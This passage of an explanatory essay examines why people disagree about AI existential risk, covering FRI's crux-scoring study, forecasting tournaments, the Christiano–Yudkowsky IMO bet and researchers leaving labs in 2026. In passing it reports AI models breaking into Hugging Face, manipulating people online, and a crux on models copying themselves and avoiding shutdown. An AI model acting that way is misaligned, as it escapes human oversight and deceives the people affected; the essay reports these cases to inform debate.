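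In 2023, FRI tried the scores on 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the full results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

### Value of information

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 she will learn that several leading alignment researchers have become much less worried. If they have, her own estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if they haven't, it will rise to 29.7%. Rosenberg and colleagues use these figures to illustrate a good question for a worried person, and they asked their participants a similar one.

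Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, average

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%,

which is her present estimate. This must be so if her beliefs are coherent. She expects a fall of 18.8 points with a probability of 20% and a rise of 4.7 points with a probability of 80%, and these cancel out. If she expected to be at 30% on average after hearing the answer, she would already have reason to be at 30%. She can think that a rise is more likely than a fall, as she does here, but only if the possible fall is correspondingly larger. Someone who says "I'm at 10% now, but I'm sure I'll be much more worried in two years" should be more worried today.

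The rule also limits how far someone with a very low estimate can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot coherently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or above, because 10% of 1% is already the full 0.1%.

Value of information measures how much uncertainty the answer removes. Let *u* be the person's present estimate, *y* the chance they give to a "yes", and *u*₁ and *u*₀ their estimates after a "yes" and a "no". The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

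H(*u*) = −*u* log *u* − (1 − *u*) log(1 − *u*),

which is zero for someone who is certain either way and highest at 50%. Value of information is the expected fall in entropy. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it as

H(*u*) − *y*·H(*u*₁) − (1 − *y*)·H(*u*₀).

With logarithms to base 10, this formula reproduces the figures in the 2023 study. The woman's present entropy is 0.244. A "yes" would reduce it to 0.101, while a "no" would raise it to 0.264, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is. The average of the two, weighted by the chance of each answer, is 0.232, so the question is worth about 0.013.

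We can judge that number by comparing it with the value of an oracle who could tell her whether AI will cause a catastrophe. The oracle would remove all of her uncertainty, which is worth 0.244, so the question about alignment researchers is worth about 5% as much. Rosenberg and colleagues report most of their results as percentages of this maximum, which also lets us compare people who start from very different estimates.

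The researchers chose a logarithmic score because many participants had estimates far below 1%. They thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%, though it is much smaller in percentage points.

### Dramatic warning signs

When asked what would change their minds, people often describe something spectacular. Suppose the same woman says her estimate would jump to 95% if an AI seized control of a country's power grid, and she gives this a one-in-a-thousand chance. If it doesn't happen, her estimate will fall only from 25% to 24.93%. This question is worth about 0.2% as much as the oracle, and one twenty-sixth as much as the question about alignment researchers, because she will almost certainly learn next to nothing from it.

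Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. One example from their study was AIs killing large and increasing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if this happened, but gave it only about a 0.25% chance. It can still be worth agreeing on a red flag in advance, so that people know how to react if it appears. But two people who choose one as their main crux will probably still disagree in 2030 and have nothing new to discuss.

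### Value of discrimination

A question can be very informative for one person and do nothing to bring two people together. Value of discrimination therefore compares their disagreement now with their expected disagreement after the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by asking what each person would gain, on a logarithmic scoring rule for forecasts, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. For two people with estimates *a* and *b*, the two gains add up to

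D = (*a* − *b*) × [log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*b*/(1 − *b*))].

Value of discrimination is then

D now − *y*·(D after "yes") − (1 − *y*)·(D after "no").

The two people should expect to disagree less if the result is positive and more if it is negative. They will usually have different values of *y*, which the researchers combine by taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The study's best shared crux was whether METR, or a project like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The median pair for this question were a skeptic and a concerned participant, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Blake gave it a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which are odds of 0.176 and 0.460. The geometric mean of those odds is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2%.

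| | Blake's estimate of the risk | Yael's estimate of the risk | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected value of D after the answer is 0.467, which is 5.35% lower than now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the current gap of 22.7 points and get 21.48. Averaging the gaps in points gives 21.7. By either method, the best crux in the study is expected to remove about one point of a disagreement of nearly 23.

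Blake's view would hardly change whether or not evaluators found these abilities. If they did find them, Blake and Yael would be further apart. The expected agreement comes from the more likely case, in which evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes less worried.

Coherent people can expect someone else's estimate to move in a known direction, though not their own. Yael gives the discovery a 31.5% chance and so expects to stay at 22.9% on average. Blake thinks the discovery is less likely and so expects Yael to come down to about 21%. Their combined probability for the discovery, 22.2%, lies between their views, so the score shows some narrowing. If Yael is right about how likely the discovery is, the expected narrowing is zero.

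METR's May 2026 report suggests that agents inside AI companies did not yet meet the last condition, avoiding shutdown, though there are still four years left for them to do so.

### What the participants did

An adversarial collaboration is a joint study by people who disagree and settle in advance what evidence would count for each side. FRI recruited 11 skeptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier FRI tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant fields. The other 11 participants, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. FRI expected them to put the chance of extinction above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

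The work took eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read standard arguments about the danger and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

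The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 of the best into questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four into questions that took about an hour. For each one, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the risk after a "no" from the rule that the average of the two risks, weighted by the chance of each answer, must equal the participant's present estimate.

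The two groups ended almost as far apart as they began. The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4, as a reason. Some skeptics raised their estimates and others lowered them.

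Other adversarial collaborations have also rarely ended with one side adopting the other's view. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in one whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave an answer too complicated to classify. Several in the last group said both theories had become more precise.

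### Which questions mattered to whom

The table shows how much the median member of each group would learn from some of the questions, as a percentage of what an oracle would tell them.

| Question, to be answered by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 2.43% | 0.00% |
| Are two major powers officially at war for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0.00% |
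| Is there a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful thinkers accept? | 1.51% | 0.01% |
| Do evaluators find that models can copy themselves, gain resources and avoid shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Does the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Are superforecasters over 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100? | 0.00% | 0.45% |
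| Does the American economy grow by 4% a year or more on average? | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Does the American government require tests before companies deploy AI? | 0.00% | 0.00% |

These figures are low partly because each is the median for a single question. Participants differed greatly over which question mattered most, and each person's own best question usually scored higher. It was worth 5.3% of the oracle for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median skeptic.

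Each group would learn most from people like themselves changing their minds. The study's researchers doubt that this is simple deference. If people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds by 2030, something has probably happened that would persuade you too. But the skeptics did not trust alignment researchers' reasoning, so a question about those researchers would push the groups apart more than any other in the study. In the median pair for that question, a concerned participant called Riley would probably learn that they were still worried, which would raise Riley's estimate from 30% to about 34%. The estimate of a skeptic called Claire would stay near zero whatever the alignment researchers said.

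Whether the two groups' top cruxes overlapped depends on the measure. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that they did not, apart from this interest in their peers, but they ranked the skeptics' questions by raw value of information, which puts the question about evaluators eighth. Ranked by value of information as a percentage of the oracle, it comes second for the skeptics. It was also the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions. The next best question was the top crux for only seven pairs.

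Many popular subjects were weak cruxes. Six questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether AI would become a partisan issue and whether AI could write top-ten phone apps and respectable review articles by itself. Some of these may have failed because of their wording. One question, for instance, required four published demonstrations that AIs tend to seek power and resources whatever their goals. Participants cared about whether AIs have this tendency, but thought researchers could produce the demonstrations too easily.

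One question asked about AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that relied on their own AI models, according to The New York Times and Anthropic's paper. Though both groups had thought such an event unlikely, it was not a crux for either. The median skeptic had expected a "yes" to make almost no difference, and the median concerned participant had expected to be slightly less worried.

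People can also agree that something is important and draw opposite conclusions from it. Participants considered whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned group found this more informative than any question about 2030. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried and eight said it would make them less worried. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others that people had managed to control it. Anyone who proposes economic growth as a crux should therefore ask whether it would make the other person more or less worried.

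### Four explanations for the disagreement

By the end of the study, both groups could summarise the other's best arguments in terms close to those the other side used. The concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought extinction would need many separate things to go wrong and that killing every last person is hard. This is evidence against what some readers of FRI's earlier work had suspected before the study, that skeptics simply hadn't absorbed the arguments. The researchers call the evidence moderate in one part of their report and strong in another. Moderate seems right, because some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating how strong it is.

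The groups also expected different things to happen by 2030, but this explained little of their disagreement. Any one near-term question accounted for only about 5% to 10% of it. Several answers together might account for more, but the researchers didn't ask participants how they would react to combinations. They also point out that a single question could hardly do much better, because if two people knew of a question that would settle most of their dispute, they would probably have used it to get closer already.

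The groups' longer-term expectations explained more of their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But the skeptics' median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Skeptics expected that the last few important tasks would need people for a long time, that robots would lag behind software, or that society would choose not to deploy such AI widely.

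The groups were much closer on the chance that, within 1,000 years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make average well-being very low. The median skeptic put it at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. The concerned participants expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the centuries. This difference in timing matters for disputes about research, because someone who expects the danger in 2300 has little reason to object that a lab's next model leaves less time to prepare.

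The last explanation was that the two groups saw the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long chains of reasoning usually fail somewhere. They wanted real demonstrations of danger. The concerned group gave more weight to theory, and often started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has been bad for others. Skeptics multiplied the chances of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group multiplied the chances of everything that must go right for it to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues found these differences throughout the discussions but did not measure them, so this is their most tentative finding.

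*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on a popular podcast, takes the study as evidence that people disagree about AI risk mainly because they have different models of cause and effect, and much less because they have different morals. This is plausible for forecasts, which are what the study asked for. But people's moral convictions would have had little effect on their predictions of a catastrophe, and they have much more influence on whether people call a risk reckless.

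### How far to trust the results

Each group had only 11 people, so the ranking of cruxes is uncertain. A few questions, such as the one about alignment researchers, stayed near the top when the researchers allowed for chance, but the researchers could not reliably rank many of the others. The finding that the groups barely converged is better supported, since it rests on hundreds of hours of work by people who were strongly encouraged to engage.

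Recruitment is a bigger problem. FRI chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence about people with moderate views. Most skeptics were general forecasters, while most of the concerned group worked on AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their reasoning came from their training and how much from their opinions about AI. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the study as the skeptics.

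The definition of catastrophe was very narrow, requiring either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover of the world that left billions of people alive and productive would not count. One commenter on FRI's summary thought extinction was about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI in general, and that the emphasis on extinction might be misleading. Still, the definition can't account for most of the gap. When the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 1% and 32%.

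There is also little evidence that people can predict how they would react to events. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on the question about escalating killings by AI, their median estimate of the risk after a "yes" was 37%. It fell to 17% after they spent an hour on it, with individual answers ranging from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several lowered them that same spring because policymakers had begun to pay attention.

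Participants also answered as observers, considering what they would learn about the state of the world from an event. For example, someone might be more worried if governments passed strict AI laws, even though they think the laws would help, because they believe only frightening events would get them passed. A dispute about research usually needs estimates of cause and effect instead, because *r* and *c* in the break-even inequality describe what a lab's work causes. Two people who borrow FRI's method should say which kind of estimate they are giving.

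### Looking for better cruxes

FRI invited readers to find better questions than its own. In a companion study, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 more questions, which they arranged in branching diagrams showing how one event would change the chances of the next.

AI might eventually help with the search. Dai and colleagues gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, where people bet on future events. For each, a model had to propose a smaller question whose answer would arrive within a set 30-day period. The researchers compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that answer with its average in the 24 hours after. Even the best models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing. But scores closely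 tracked the models' general ability, so today's stronger models may do better. There is no market on whether a lab does more harm than good, so people in this dispute would have to supply their own estimates.

### Scoring a dispute about recklessness

The skeptics and the concerned disagreed about the size of the risk, but Coxon and Hubinger do not seem to. A question whose answer would change both men's estimates of extinction equally could be very informative without helping to settle whether people should work at Anthropic. Even when people do disagree about the size of the risk, resolving that disagreement may not settle what to do. One of the study's skeptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity.

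To score cruxes in a dispute about recklessness, people can estimate how likely it is that a lab's work lowers the risk on balance, rather than how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a defender of the lab says 70% and a critic says 30%. They then consider two possible cruxes, whether developers can restore their ability to monitor models and whether the same methods will keep working on the next few generations of models.

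| | Defender | Critic | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the repairs keep working | 60% | 20% | |
| Chance that the lab lowers the risk, now | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| The same, if the repairs keep working | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| The same, if they fail | 47.5% | 20% | 27.5 |

Combining their forecasts gives the repairs a 38% chance of working, and the expected gap falls from 40 points to about 23. This is also a double crux in the ordinary sense, because the critic would think the lab probably helps if the repairs worked, and the defender would think it probably doesn't if they failed. The scores don't measure this. If failure lowered the defender only to 55%, the question could still score well, even though the defender would think the lab probably helps either way.

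A real pair should expect a smaller improvement, since FRI's participants found no crux nearly as good in eight weeks. The two people should also write down their numbers separately before comparing them, so that neither adjusts to the other. They should then check that each person's two possible estimates, weighted by probability, average to that person's present estimate. The defender's do, because 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 70%. If they didn't, the defender would need to rethink at least one of the four numbers before the score meant anything.

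## What other debates, bets and events show about changing minds

The 2023 study, in which neither group changed its views much, is the closest thing to a test of whether looking for cruxes helps people agree about AI risk. Nobody had formally studied double crux when CFAR wrote its handbook, and no controlled trial seems to have appeared since. The rest of the evidence comes from tournaments, bets and public arguments organised for other purposes. For each, we can ask whether the opponents found a shared crux, whether anyone learned the answer, and whether that changed anyone's verdict.

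### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

The skeptics in the 2023 study had taken part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics went through four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers gave them an incentive both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

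Even so, few participants changed their minds. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. FRI had also asked about events in the next few years, hoping to learn whether the people who forecast those events best would agree about the distant future.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

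| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The specialists did better on all four AI tests, but superforecasters did better on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. The superforecasters had expected slower progress than the specialists in both fields, so they were further off on AI and closer on hydrogen. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple prediction that nothing would change, partly because many questions were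 about unlikely events that did not happen.

FRI also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. So a newcomer has little reason to choose between the worried and unworried views of AI based on their supporters' forecasting records. More of the questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%.

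### The odds of an AI winning gold

In November 2021 Christiano debated takeoff speed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy over several years before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky expected a more abrupt change, perhaps with little economic effect beforehand. They looked for a prediction that they disagreed about and could check soon.

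Christiano and Yudkowsky had difficulty finding a bet that would test their disagreement. Christiano offered to bet on economic growth, giving a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked close, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but found no clear disagreement that they could check in time.

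They did disagree about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as more than 16%. Christiano had raised his estimate a lot after looking at past problems. He mainly doubted that AI could solve the hardest problems, which he gave less than a 4% chance. But an AI might win gold without solving those if the year's other problems happened to suit it, so the result they could score was a rough measure of the ability he doubted.

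They scored the forecasts in bits, where one bit doubles the weight an observer gives to one person relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain

log₂(16% / 8%) = 1 bit.

If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only log₂(92% / 84%), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought gold unlikely. An observer who had trusted them equally would give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight after a gold medal, but would give Christiano only 52% if there was none. One commenter thought even this was too large an update, since neither man had studied the question closely. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

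In July 2025, in the last year the forecast covered, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. Both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff, by solving all of the six problems except the hardest. Christiano had written that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, but that he would change his mind less if the AI could not solve the hardest problems.

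That was a commitment about timelines, though, and the debate had been about takeoff speed. Someone could accept that powerful AI will arrive sooner and still expect it to arrive gradually. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* argued afterwards that a steady trend would have predicted the medal. It starts from OpenAI's o3, which could complete tasks that take people 20 minutes with 80% reliability. Three doublings in nine months would bring that to 160 minutes, more than the 90 minutes contestants have for each problem. A reader objected that it is easy to find such a trend once the result is known. But if the argument is right, Yudkowsky won the forecast through the kind of smooth progress Christiano expects.

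The two men had therefore found a clear disagreement and learned the answer, but it was not a double crux for takeoff speed. By the time the result came, one commenter on Christiano's post had lost track of which beliefs had led to the two forecasts. People who make a bet like this should write down the odds and what each side will conclude about the original dispute if it wins or loses.

### Estimates of accident risk in virology

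Scientists had more data in a similar dispute about reckless research a decade ago. In 2014 the American government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful, and began reviewing the experiments' risks and benefits (Selgelid, 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*) supported the pause and estimated that a year of such work on influenza in one laboratory had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier (2015, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*) estimated that an infection at his laboratory in Rotterdam would spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

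Both sides started from the same American records, which listed four infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at the relevant safety level. The table converts Fouchier's per-person figures to apply to a laboratory with ten workers.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a worker is infected in a year | 1 in 500 | Less than 1 in a million |
| Chance that the infection then spreads | 5% to 60% | 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 33,000 |
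| Chance of both in a year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000 in the first row and 20,000 in the second, or roughly 40 million when multiplied together. Part of the difference arises because Lipsitch and Inglesby used the record of laboratories in general, while Fouchier described one laboratory with sealed cabinets, vaccinated staff and a quarantine policy. He also pointed out that none of the four recorded infections involved a virus.

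Most of the gap comes from the numbers Fouchier gave to these precautions. He assumed that physical protection and training made infection at least ten times less likely, though he said the true figure was unknown. He also assumed that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker shed a hundred times less virus, and that quarantine would make spread another hundred times less likely. But quarantine and prompt drug treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, quarantine could make spread only about nine times less likely. The two sides would therefore have done well to investigate together how often exposures go unnoticed.

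They criticised each other in print instead. In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out that even with no viral infections on record, the true infection rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years. Here that is about 0.15%, not far below their original 0.2%. They added that viruses had infected workers in high-security laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories often fail to report accidents.

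Without waiting for them to agree, the government commissioned an assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in American research of this kind would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. That range covers the whole country, so it implies a lower risk per laboratory than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, but it is still millions of times higher than Fouchier's.

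In 2017 the government issued guidance and then a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund, replacing the pause with decisions about individual projects. Neither side's estimate required this change. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* notes that officials approved new experiments without notifying the public, and that this came to light in January 2019. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* noted in 2023 that scientists had never resolved the controversy and that COVID-19 had revived it.

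People arguing about AI labs have no equivalent of those 2,044 laboratory-years, so we should not expect their estimates to be closer together. But the virologists' calculations show how to find the source of a large disagreement. When both sides multiply a series of probabilities, they can compare them one by one and start with the one on which they differ most.

### When opponents can test the question together

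Two happiness researchers, Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, had a much easier disagreement to settle. Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it keeps rising. He and Kahneman then worked together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023.

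Kahneman and Killingsworth suspected that happiness levels off as income grows only among people who are already unhappy. They tested this on Killingsworth's data and found that happiness did level off among the least happy people but kept rising with income for everyone else. They also worked out why their earlier studies had disagreed, and both changed their conclusions. Kahneman's survey questions could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, and Killingsworth had looked only at average happiness.

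They could do this because the data already existed, both accepted the way Killingsworth had measured happiness, and the same analysis could show either answer. Nobody can test in this way whether a one-year pause would halve the risk from superintelligence. The questions in the AI dispute that most resemble the one about income are narrower, such as whether a monitoring fix still works on the next model, or whether a lab's product team used a particular safety result.

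### How a public event moved its audience

Opinions about AI risk do change, at least among people new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why superhuman AI might kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

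About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed the same anonymous survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Afterwards, 29 people chose a higher range than before, six chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

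| How much they already knew | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about the subject before.) The newcomers' views changed a lot for an hour-long event. Their confidence also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Before the event, people who knew more about the subject gave estimates similar to everyone else's. Afterwards they tended to give lower ones, so the event created a difference of opinion between the newcomers and the well informed.

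The experts' result is weak because it depends on two people. But it fits the tournament, where people who had already heard the arguments rarely changed their minds. Someone who has worked on AI safety for years is unlikely to leave or join a lab because of a talk.

We can't tell how much of the change came from the strength of the arguments. The study had no comparison group, and nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later. Soares gave the talk, co-wrote the book he was promoting and co-wrote the study. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. An equally good talk by a skeptic might have moved newcomers the other way.

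We also learn little from the survey about disputes over research. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But that wording came from a 2023 statement that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed, so a person can agree with it completely and still run a frontier lab.

### Who left the labs in 2026

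Some well-informed people did change their minds in 2026 about where to work. Benton left Anthropic for METR. Josh Engels and Bilal Chughtai, two safety researchers at Google DeepMind, announced their departures in September, and Engels also joined METR.

All three referred to recent events. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentioned that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face and that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. He thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck. Chughtai cited the same break-in as a sign of what misaligned superintelligence might do, according to Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reports that Engels also pointed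 to incidents from the previous few weeks.

None of the three said that he would have stayed without the incidents, so their cases don't show that incidents change minds where arguments fail. Benton's main stated reason was that he doubts governments will find the will to restrain AI while the public cannot see what happens inside the companies, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) reports that Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and told readers that he wanted to study where misalignment comes from and whether researchers are on track to solve it. Both reasons depend on what someone can achieve outside a lab, and METR was gaining much more access to the companies at the time. The appeal of a better job outside the labs may have influenced them as much as the incidents did.

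Hubinger, who was Benton's manager at Anthropic, knew about the same incidents and stayed. Benton writes that many of his former colleagues are terrified and feel trapped, because they may take part in enormous harm if they continue but will be replaced by less conscientious people if they stop.

Departures are a poor guide to how evidence changes minds, because most people who stay say nothing in public. Suppose an incident persuades five researchers to resign and convinces 15 others that their safety work is more necessary than ever. Newspapers report only the five resignations, and a reader concludes that the incident turned people against the labs. Even a statement by someone who stayed can support this impression. The Indian Express attributed Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction to Coxon and gave it as Coxon's reason for quitting.

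People's accounts of their own reasons are also uncertain, whether they left or stayed. Bengio says he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his research. A resignation letter may give the reasons that persuaded its writer, or the ones that sounded best afterwards. We would learn more if everyone on a safety team wrote down once a year what would make them leave, and someone compared those answers with what the team members did after the next serious incident.

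## What to do when the facts do not settle it

Even if we knew exactly what would make each member of a safety team leave, we couldn't say who was right to stay. That also depends on how much risk is acceptable and whether to believe what a company says about itself.

One way to sort out what remains of a dispute is to ask each person to suppose the other side is right about all the facts. The engineer's friend could imagine that her work at the lab would lower the risk without speeding anything up. If he would still want her to refuse the job, his remaining objection is moral. If he says he would never believe this on the lab's word, his objection is about trust, and evidence from another source could still change his mind.

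### How much of the dispute is about values

*Why They Disagree*, which the business school INSEAD first issued as a working paper, tries to measure how often disputes about AI are ultimately about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used AI models to extract arguments from almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. The models split each argument into premises and labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, claim about cause and effect, definition or value judgement.

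The researchers compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found about 7,500 pairs with contradictory conclusions. They then looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed, and separated the root disagreements from those that would disappear if a deeper one were resolved.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
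| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present and past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI's catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy said that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

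The working paper's original summary reported no significant disagreement on moral values. It traced the dispute to different assumptions about whether AI's makers design it and can therefore control it, or whether its behaviour emerges in ways they cannot foresee.

Podcast guests are a poor sample of the people who study AI risk. One host chose them, many are famous entrepreneurs or scientists from other fields, and they were speaking to a general audience. Guests who made many claims also count more heavily, because the researchers compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 arguments the models extracted, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements.

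LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Coxon and Hubinger agree that it is dangerous but disagree about what to do. Values may matter more in the second kind of dispute. The researchers also compared the views of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio on jobs. Both expected AI to eliminate many jobs, and two of their four root disagreements were about values, including whether a change that benefits people on average still calls for urgent action. That is only one pair, however, and values were a small part of the jobs debate as a whole.

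### Acceptable risk, consent and taking part

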